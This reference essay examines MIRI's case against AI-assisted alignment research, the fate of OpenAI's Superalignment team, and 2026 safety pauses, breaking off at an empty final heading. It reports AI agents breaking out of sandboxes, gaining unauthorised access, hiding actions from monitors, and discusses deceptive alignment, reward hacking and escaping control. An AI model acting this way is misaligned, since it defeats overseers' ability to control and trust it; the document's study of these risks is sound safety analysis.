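# Evidence from 2023 to 2026 on MIRI's rejection of AI-assisted alignment research

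## MIRI's case against having AI do alignment research

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check its work. AI companies have partial methods for aligning today's systems but no accepted method for systems far more capable than the people supervising them. One proposed solution is AI-assisted alignment research, which means using AI systems to do part or all of the research needed to align later, stronger systems. Developers would build a system about as good at research as a person, satisfy themselves that it is trustworthy, and have it work out how to align its successors.

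The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds that people cannot rely on AI to do alignment research. Its best-known members are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it, and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI, an AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity) as a technical problem, and says its efforts failed. It mainly did technical research from 2000 until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). Since changing strategy in 2024, it has told policymakers and the public that the world needs a halt to frontier AI, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

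The plan that MIRI rejects is taken seriously elsewhere in the field. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, though the paper also criticises the plan. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had recently joined the company's board. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope, as Patel summarises it in *Paul Christiano* (2026), is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

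### The proposal

Jan Leike gave the idea its present form in 2022 when, as head of alignment at OpenAI, he proposed a minimal viable product for alignment, meaning an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up research on aligning the next one. That year, OpenAI listed training AI systems to do alignment research as one part of its approach. In July 2023, it announced a Superalignment team to pursue the idea, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Anthropic's researchers still cited the two men for the idea in August 2026, in a paper on their own automated alignment researchers. These agents (language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) propose, run and analyse alignment experiments.

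Leike explained the plan in Filan's interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team wanted to work out how to align superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027, and OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort. The team would first train a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher, then ask it to solve the rest of the problem. "Human-level" was a loose term, since language models could already recall more facts than any person but were worse at arithmetic than most. Leike pictured people handing over one type of task after another and concentrating on whatever remained.

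Leike sorted the tasks into two kinds. The first is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and reading the results, which he expected the field to automate anyway. The second is specific to alignment and includes deciding which experiments would improve human oversight, how to make progress in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), and what to do next after finishing a paper. The team was to automate this second kind itself. Leike thought these tasks mattered more because alignment was still vague and confusing and its experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

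Leike wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to increase research output up to a thousandfold. If human time is the bottleneck and AI does a share *f* of the work, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*), which is 10 at 90%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. But if people must read, test and argue about each result before anyone can use it, AI can take over much less than 99.9% of the work, and the gain is much smaller too.

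Leike expected the first automated researcher to work out how to align its own next version, rather than tackle superintelligence directly. Each version would then bring more ability to aligning the one after it. The later research might look quite different from anything people do now, and Leike mentioned formal verification and learning algorithms with theoretical guarantees. He shared the common belief that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method at the time, would not be enough to align superintelligence. RLHF trains a model towards outputs that human raters score highly, so it depends on the raters understanding what the system is doing. He saw scalable oversight, a set of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work, as a next step.

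Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, put to Leike an objection much like MIRI's. An AI that can do this research has to be creative, plan towards a goal and be very good at thinking about misalignment, and that combination may be dangerous in itself. Filan also asked what would be left for such a system to solve if OpenAI could already align it. Leike answered that this was "ultimately" an empirical question, because it is hard to say in which order models gain skills as they grow. He suggested that developers could measure how well a model lies, or how well it would copy its own weights out of the company, and compare that with how much it helps with alignment.

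Leike also denied that the system needs long-run goals. Researchers can give it small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a finished paper, and then string the results together. A person judges whether each step looks like a good direction, so training does not require waiting years to find out whether the project succeeded. This would make the system less capable than it could be, but Leike thought OpenAI could accept the loss because an automated researcher used in-house does not have to compete in a market. Filan was not fully persuaded, because choosing the next experiment well seems to require having the whole problem in view. Leike replied that the broader goals could be put into the prompt.

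Another worry was that an AI able to do alignment research could also improve AI in general and so bring superintelligence closer. Leike pointed out that large training runs take months, during which people can still use the current system. He added that many more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so an equal boost to both would help alignment more. The second argument holds only if the boost is equal, and there is some reason to doubt that, because Leike himself expected the field to automate the engineering tasks without any special effort, while the tasks specific to alignment needed a dedicated team.

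In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work into empirical research (designing and running experiments towards a given aim), conceptual research (choosing the aim, how to reach it and how to measure progress) and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. He expects agents to manage the empirical part first. He counts benchmark design as conceptual, although it is often the hardest part of an experiment in present practice. Proposals also differ in how much they delegate to AI. In modest versions, an AI flags suspicious behaviour in another model or searches for an algorithm that scores better on criteria people wrote. MIRI's objections apply most strongly to the most ambitious version, in which people hand over the entire question and check a small sample of the answers.

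### The exchange of September 2021

Yudkowsky had argued against the idea almost two years before the Superalignment team existed. On 5 September 2021, he debated the difficulty of alignment with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, in a text chat that Soares moderated and MIRI published. In a preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any point in it as his main argument, explaining that he chooses his arguments according to what the other person doubts.

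Ngo opened by agreeing that people would find it very hard to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more hopeful because he expected AIs to do most of the work from a certain point on.

Yudkowsky started from a deadline. Once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of human ability, he expected at best three months to two years in which only a few actors have it and can choose not to scale it up to a lethal level. After that, too many actors would have it and one of them would destroy the world. He concluded that someone has to use the first AGI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people could do this without AGI, they could do it now, and he knew of no way they could. His stock example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which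 AI runs. He said that he did not plan to do this and used it only to show how much power a pivotal act would take.

Ngo proposed a different pivotal act, using AI to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky replied that this seemed to require extreme levels of alignment and work in "extremely dangerous regimes". He argued that anyone able to do it would be more sensible to perform some other pivotal act first, one that needed less advanced alignment. He thought people were unlikely to survive, and his hope was that they could do so by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems. He called that work lethally dangerous, but less so than two tasks that solving alignment seemed to require, having the AI write AI code and having it model human psychology in tremendous detail.

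MIRI ranks alignment research as more dangerous than nanotechnology, probably because of what else an AI could do with the two skills involved, writing AI code and modeling people. A system that writes AI code well can build a successor or alter itself, and one that models people in detail can manipulate its overseers.

Ngo asked whether the danger came from a lack of human oversight, and suggested that solving intellectual problems is safer than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever the task is called. In his view, an intellectual problem is dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about a domain where harmful strategies are easy to find. He expected 98% of the first workable alignment solution to consist of keeping the AI from thinking about such topics at all. If he is right, alignment research is one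 of the last tasks to give an AI.

Their most concrete disagreement was about whether a system can be intelligent without pursuing goals. Ngo thought that a system trained mainly to predict would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue their aims. Humans evolved in environments where they had to act constantly to survive, and that may be why they seek power. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do various reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. Ngo argued that even if very high intelligence does eventually bring real-world goals with it, there may be a wide range of intelligence between human level and that point, and AIs in that range could help people solve alignment.

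Yudkowsky replied by analogy that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because training for the first skill also produces the second. A developer might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. He told Ngo that someone who does not know what deep problem-solving consists of will systematically imagine abilities to be more separable than they are. As evidence, he mentioned that people design cars without a brain region for car design, and that GPT-3 had turned out more general than his old debating partner, the economist Robin Hanson, would have predicted. Yet he considered GPT-3 a mass of shallow memorised patterns and suspected that simply enlarging such models would not produce a true AGI.

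He conceded, among other things, that a shallow system might prove a theorem mildly beyond human reach, and that an AGI of very modest intelligence would probably be safe to question. But he denied that helping with alignment overlaps significantly with proving such a theorem.

Ngo's case depended on a gap between useful and dangerous ability, and Yudkowsky expected little or none. Neither man offered a measurement of the gap, and in 2021 no AI was good enough at research to settle the question. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had had little luck explaining what scientific ability and the ability to take over the world have in common. His argument from estimation bias was meant to work without that explanation. It gives people a reason to distrust their own sense of how separable two abilities are, but it does not by itself show how separable they are.

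### The points of 2022

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He prefaced it with two qualifications that his critics sometimes miss. First, he set a low bar for alignment and would accept a powerful AI that carries out some pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing over a billion people. Second, he thought people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. The difficulty, in his view, is that they have little time and must get it right the first time they run a system strong enough to kill them.

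Points 5 to 7 argue against relying on weak, harmless AI. A system can be safe because it is weak, but then it does not stop another company from building a lethal one six months later. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is safe but prevents nothing. He argues that people need a pivotal act, meaning one powerful enough to stop every other developer, and that there are no weak pivotal acts. If people cannot already perform such an act, it requires an AI that can do things they could not have worked out for themselves, and that AI's safety could not come merely from weakness. Applied to alignment research, the argument implies that an automated researcher may be either too weak to make a decisive difference before the deadline or strong enough to be dangerous.

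Points 10 to 13 concern whether alignment achieved in safe conditions will hold in dangerous ones. In ordinary training, developers run a model, score its outputs and adjust it. They cannot do this with outputs that would kill them, so they have to instil good behaviour in safe conditions and it has to hold in dangerous ones (point 10). They also cannot practise the decisive act itself, because they cannot fail at it a thousand times and try again (point 11). A more intelligent system has new options in the world and new ways of thinking, and problems that developers suppressed at a lower level of intelligence may come back (point 12).

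Point 13 is that many problems will not appear in weak systems. Yudkowsky's example is a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is in order to deceive its developers. If one knows nothing further and guesses that deception falls in the middle of the order in which problems appear, he roughly estimates that half of them appear only after it does. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early in the laboratory. For that to be enough, they would have to foresee every problem, reproduce each in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the real thing. Yudkowsky thinks this sounds hard, though he does not consider it useless.

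Yudkowsky's point 30 is about outputs that people cannot check. He argues that any pivotal act beyond present human ability will draw on things the AI has figured out and people have not, so people cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the AI's plan will do. An AI whose plan they could follow completely in advance would have to be much weaker than people in that domain. He concludes that there is no output that people can check and then use to save the world.

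This argument skips a step when applied to research, because people may be able to verify a result they could not have found. A mathematical proof, for example, may take years to find and an afternoon to check. Point 30 is also about plans of action, whereas an alignment researcher produces methods and theories. Extending the argument to alignment research requires the further assumption that alignment theories are more like untested plans than like proofs, because the decisive test is to run a dangerous system and see what happens. That assumption is plausible for some parts of the field and much less so for others.

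Towards the end of the list, Yudkowsky wrote that the alignment field was making no real progress, could not recognise progress if it occurred, and would mostly produce noise if given more money. He added that nobody had a written plan that survived a few minutes of criticism.

Many alignment researchers did not share these assumptions. They expected no sudden jump from harmless systems to world-ending ones. They also expected that no project would get far ahead, that misalignment would show up early and often, and that smaller disasters would come before any large one. In that case, people could achieve the goal of a pivotal act through a long period of ordinary work, gradually getting better at overseeing the AIs they have. They thought an automated researcher could therefore be useful without being decisive on its own.

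### How MIRI restated the case

In 2022, Soares criticised other researchers' plans because, in his view, most of them avoided the hard part, which comes when an AI's abilities begin to work far outside its training but its alignment does not. Yudkowsky brought the argument to a wider public in early 2023 with an article in *TIME*. He wrote that OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, and that merely hearing of this plan should alarm any sensible person. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing.

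MIRI stated its full position in 2025 in *The Problem*, an essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Soares and Yudkowsky. The essay discusses AI-assisted alignment research only briefly. MIRI calls plans to align ASI using unaligned AIs "similarly unsound" and refers readers to its 2024 paper, *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, for the hazards of giving such systems work as complex as alignment research. The rest of the essay gives the supporting arguments.

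One argument develops what Yudkowsky had told Ngo. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour, because a system can finish a long project only if it anticipates obstacles, works around them and keeps going when something unexpected happens. The essay uses Stockfish, a chess program, to show that this doesn't require human-like desires: Stockfish keeps pursuing a win whatever its opponent does. If such a system has a goal its developers did not intend, their attempts to correct it or shut it down are also obstacles. Leike's plan to divide research into short tasks is an attempt to get the research done without a system that pursues goals this persistently. How well it succeeds depends on whether anyone can divide alignment research into such short tasks, which Filan had doubted.

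MIRI also argues that methods may not carry over by comparing tests of an AI to giving a person power in a board game while they know someone is watching, which doesn't show whether they would abuse great power. MIRI holds that a test in which the AI has no real chance to take over differs in kind from a situation in which it does. It grants that a theory of intelligence might someday connect the two, but says developers could test that theory only once under real conditions. On checking the AI's work, the essay argues, as Leike had also accepted, that RLHF breaks down when people are not smart enough to understand the solutions they are rating.

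In the essay, MIRI is harsher on the AI companies. It describes their efforts on ASI alignment as minimal and often a fig leaf against regulation, and cites OpenAI's decision to disband the Superalignment team ten months after announcing it. MIRI also doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find solutions that do not kill everyone. Such a programme would need leaders who can tell good proposals from bad and would reject them all if necessary. MIRI thinks there are too few such people, and that whoever hires them would need the same rare judgement to pick them out from the many people with strong incentives to oversell their ideas.

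Chapter 11 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is about how AI companies approach alignment. The online companion page, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, lists questions for the chapter, including whether people can't "just direct AI to solve the problem for us". A supplement to the chapter, *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, addresses a related argument, that researchers need more advanced AI to study alignment at all. The reply is that existing models already provide decades of work. For example, nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, or what goes on inside models that flatter their users, or that cheat and reportedly try to hide it.

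The supplement adds that companies which keep building stronger models after so many warning signs were obviously never building AI just to solve alignment. That inference is hasty, because a company might sincerely believe that a less careful rival would build the same thing anyway. MIRI's objection is narrow. In the rest of the reply, MIRI approves of alignment research on today's models but opposes making humanity's survival depend on research that stronger models will do later.

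MIRI's position in 2026 was much the same, with the emphasis on policy. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. As of early November, the recent posts listed on MIRI's updates page covered topics such as China's statements on AI governance, a workshop on technical governance and AI executives' calls for a slowdown. None dealt with automated alignment research. Yudkowsky did discuss the subject in August, when he debated Geoffrey Irving, who is chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution and co-wrote the AI Security Institute's paper. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky says he expects superalignment, the alignment of superintelligence, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.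 He therefore does not share MIRI's view of how hard the underlying problem is, although he is one of the people who warn most specifically about automated alignment research.

In 2021, Yudkowsky assumed that the world would not stop developing AI, and much of his argument depended on the resulting deadline. As he argued in 2022, a weak AI that helps a little is no use if a rival destroys the world next year. MIRI now asks governments to make everyone stop. An enforced halt would push back the deadline, so this would no longer be a reason to dismiss slow help from weak systems. The objections about transfer and checking would remain, because neither depends on how much time there is.

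### Four claims

This reference divides MIRI's objections into four claims because different evidence bears on each. MIRI does not sort its objections under headings, so the names of the claims are also this reference's own.

The danger claim is that an AI able to solve alignment must already be dangerous to run. Its steps are these:

1. Aligning a superintelligence is so hard that only a system with deep and general problem-solving ability could work out how to do it.
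2. That ability does not come without others that make a system dangerous, such as planning around obstacles, writing AI code and modelling people.
3. Such a system can therefore do enormous harm if it pursues the wrong goals.
4. It will pursue the wrong goals unless somebody has already aligned it.

C: The plan needs a solution to alignment before it can deliver one.

Ngo disputed the second step. Leike mostly avoided the first, since a portfolio of small tasks may not need one system of great depth, and the system at each stage only has to align the next. An AI that makes human researchers twice as fast has not solved alignment, so the danger claim does not imply that it is dangerous. MIRI's answer to such an AI is the sponge argument, that modest help will not come in time. This claim is about deadlines and could be wrong even if the danger claim is right. The fourth step also does not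 follow from the rest of the argument alone. If methods that work on present systems kept working on somewhat stronger ones, developers could have a trustworthy AI researcher without having solved alignment for superintelligence.

The transfer claim is that alignment methods tested on safe systems will fail on dangerous ones. It assumes that developers can train and test only where a failure is survivable, that a dangerous system has options no tested system had, and that some kinds of failure first appear with those options. A system that behaves well because it is being tested would pass every test. MIRI concludes that success on weak systems gives little reason to expect success on the first dangerous one.

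The two sides disagree about whether AI will change gradually. Methods that work on the last safe system may carry over to the first dangerous one if each generation is only slightly stronger than the one before, but they will not if abilities jump or if a real chance to take over abruptly changes how the AI behaves. The claim also applies at two points in the plan. Developers must first trust the automated researcher based on tests run in safe conditions. They must then trust the methods it proposes, which they will have tried only on systems that could not kill them.

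The checking claim is that people cannot reliably tell good AI-made alignment work from bad. Some research tasks are crisp, with clear criteria for success. Others are fuzzy, and experts may disagree about the result even after seeing it. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically wrong, and much of alignment research may consist of such tasks. If people reward an AI for work that convinces them on these tasks, training favours work that errs in the same direction as their judgement.

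None of this requires scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without scheming, the plan could produce compelling safety assessments that are catastrophically misleading. Leike also acknowledges in his blog post *Alignment is not solved* that the problem of aligning systems whose actions people no longer understand is still open, and that a good part of a year's research on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 had brought little progress. He does not think that this need block automated alignment research. One reply to the checking claim, which Joe Carlsmith develops in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that people can evaluate the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself.

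MIRI's last claim, the conduct claim, is that the companies will not carry out such a plan with the care it needs. That care would require them to slow down when results are bad, turn down attractive proposals, and spend heavily on work that earns nothing. MIRI argues that the companies are racing one another, have a lax record on security and planning, and lack people with the judgement to say no. It infers that the plan they carry out will be worse than the one on paper.

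Some of the evidence for MIRI's case comes from people inside AI companies. In *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, Singh quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, as saying in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to do so. Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. His statement supports MIRI's view of the state of the science more than its view of researchers' motives. MIRI's stronger claim, that even a well-run crash programme would fail, restates its claim about checking, because it depends on whether anyone can recognise a good answer.

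Some of the four claims could be false while others remain true. If AIs capable of useful research turned out to be harmless, the danger claim would be false, but those AIs could still make persuasive mistakes. If people learned to check the work well, they would still have tested the resulting methods only on safe systems. Bad conduct can ruin the plan even if the other three objections do not apply. MIRI can therefore reject the plan without all four claims being true, while a defender has to find some answer to each.

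### What would count as evidence

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares, and the worry in its title is fair. If failures in today's systems confirm MIRI's view and successes are irrelevant because today's systems are weak, then nothing observed before the catastrophe could count against it. This is close to true of the transfer claim in its strict form, and MIRI partly concedes it by saying that developers can try a theory under the real conditions only once. The other claims are easier to test, because each has premises about things that people can already observe. In the table below, reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that the task's designers did not intend.

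| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it | How far weaker systems can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Skill at hacking, deception or escaping control arrives before skill at original alignment research, or the two rise together | AI does original alignment research that experts value while it remains poor at the dangerous skills | A long way: developers can measure both kinds of skill in every new model. An AI that only helps with research does not refute a claim about solving alignment outright |
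| Transfer | Methods that work on one model fail on a stronger one, or models behave well only when they can tell that they are under test | The same methods keep working across several large jumps in ability, including on failures that nobody trained against | In part: researchers can test the step from weak to stronger, but no safe test gives a system a real chance to take over |
| Checking | Experts accept AI-made work that later proves wrong, miss flaws that someone planted in it, or overlook reward hacking | Reviewers reliably find planted flaws, even in research that has no ready-made score | Well for honest mistakes and planted flaws; poorly for a system that understands the subject better than all its reviewers |
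| Conduct | Companies dissolve safety teams, break commitments or release systems over their own researchers' warnings | Companies keep costly commitments, report their own failures and stop work when tests go badly | Almost entirely for present behaviour, because the claim is about people. Behaviour could still change, for better or worse, as the stakes rise |

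## What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team and to later safety commitments

The conduct claim is about what companies do, so people can test it without waiting for stronger AI. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case, because the company publicly announced the plan with named leaders, a budget and a deadline.

### The terms of July 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, was to lead the team with Leike and make the problem his main research focus.

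The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher. To trust it, the team first needed a training method for tasks that people struggle to judge, and an automated search for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the model. It planned to test the whole process on models it had deliberately misaligned. OpenAI required a solution to come with evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

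OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported that Leike called this "not a small amount". But a person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, that nobody explained how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later quadrupled, a yearly 5% of the original amount would be only 1.25% of the new total.

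### How the team ended

In November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, though he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. According to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team had lost the only member with enough influence to get compute for it. In December 2023, the team still published a well-known experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

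Leike announced on 15 May 2024 that he had resigned too, and gave his reasons two days later. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. It merged their work into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a "breaking point", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and was finding it increasingly hard to do its research.

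About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary research budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between reviews. Five of these people said the shortage got worse after the attempt to dismiss Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would mean the quarrel over Altman did not start the shortage.

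Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. Leike's public statement supports their claim of a compute shortage but gives no figure. According to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute. That figure is hard to compare with the pledge without knowing whether it is a share of OpenAI's compute in 2023 or of a later, larger total. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, 1% or 2% would have been on schedule in May 2024. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the problem, not only to this team, so compute used elsewhere in the company might count towards the pledge. This is the most charitable reading, and it would be easier to accept if OpenAI had given Kahn figures.

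Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied on X, thanking Leike and writing that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing the models in development much more than theoretical ways of making later models safe. The dispute was therefore partly about method, and MIRI's transfer claim is an objection to Altman and Brockman's method too.

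More people left that summer, including John Schulman, another OpenAI founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16.

MIRI cites the disbanding as evidence of how seriously AI companies take alignment, and it is good evidence of that. OpenAI had called the work vital and had said that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, yet the team lost out when it competed for processors. The disbanding is weak evidence that the research could not have worked, because the team never built the automated researcher and, according to Kahn's source, lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas. The failure of a well-funded team after four years would have been evidence about whether the research could work, but OpenAI disbanded this one after ten months.

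### Where the plan went

Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 and went on working on automated alignment research there. The field therefore lost less than OpenAI did.

OpenAI has since reorganised its safety work several times, and press reports sometimes make the changes look more alike than they were. For example, news emerged in February 2026 that the company had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. OpenAI had set up this team in 2024 to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its closure therefore has little to do with research on aligning AI.

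A more important change came in July 2026, when OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo seen by WIRED that demands on safety were growing because the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often. Combining safety and research might give safety staff more influence over training, or it might make them less independent of the people who want to release the model. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds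 senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

The *Financial Times* then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in separate areas now hold these responsibilities. One argument for this arrangement, included in The Next Web's article, is that it places the people who analyse a risk next to the engineers who build the system. The drawback is that no single team is responsible for judging all the risks together.

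OpenAI still aims to automate research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that by its own measurements it had built an automated research intern, and it repeated its aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline. This aim is broader than the 2023 plan, which was for an automated alignment researcher. The new system is supposed to advance both deep learning and alignment, and OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher. Leike had wanted a dedicated team because he doubted that this would happen by default.

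In the same post, OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. It also says it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities, and promises to slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026.

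Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that with AI advancing so quickly, it did not make sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". In a passage of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, the new system replaces a fixed trigger with more flexible responses. The policy also has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports.

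Anthropic may be right about all of this, but the change supports the conduct claim. MIRI has to show only that competition will keep companies from stopping when the plan requires it, not that anyone at Anthropic is careless or insincere. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for no longer promising to stop. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the rule openly, and earlier versions had warned that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. Dropping the pledge also does not mean that Anthropic has trained a model the old rule would have forbidden.

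### The pauses of 2026

Within six months, both companies paused some of their training anyway.

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. A month later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and learns from scored results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was also holding back its largest planned run of this kind. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

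OpenAI says the new security work was very costly and caused major delays. It estimates that its expanded monitoring requires extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI also admits that, until the incident, it monitored only the work it considered riskiest, not every training run in which models used tools.

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in its safety framework, and further restricted work on the model. In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI, which published the figures, concluded that restricted compute will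 naturally flow into other uses. Limiting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's overall research. The earlier shutdown was different, since OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

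On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that an error in the setup of an outside evaluation had let Claude models gain unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to OODAloop, most of this training had resumed by the end of August, though some of the riskiest environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

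OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

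On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of AI agents, reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026).

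OpenAI also shelved a release during the September pause. According to Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By 19 November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists among that week's new models in *AI #195*. The next public version was therefore delayed by a matter of weeks. OpenAI may have fixed the fault in that time, but the speed of the release doesn't show whether it did.

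### Whether the pauses count against the conduct claim

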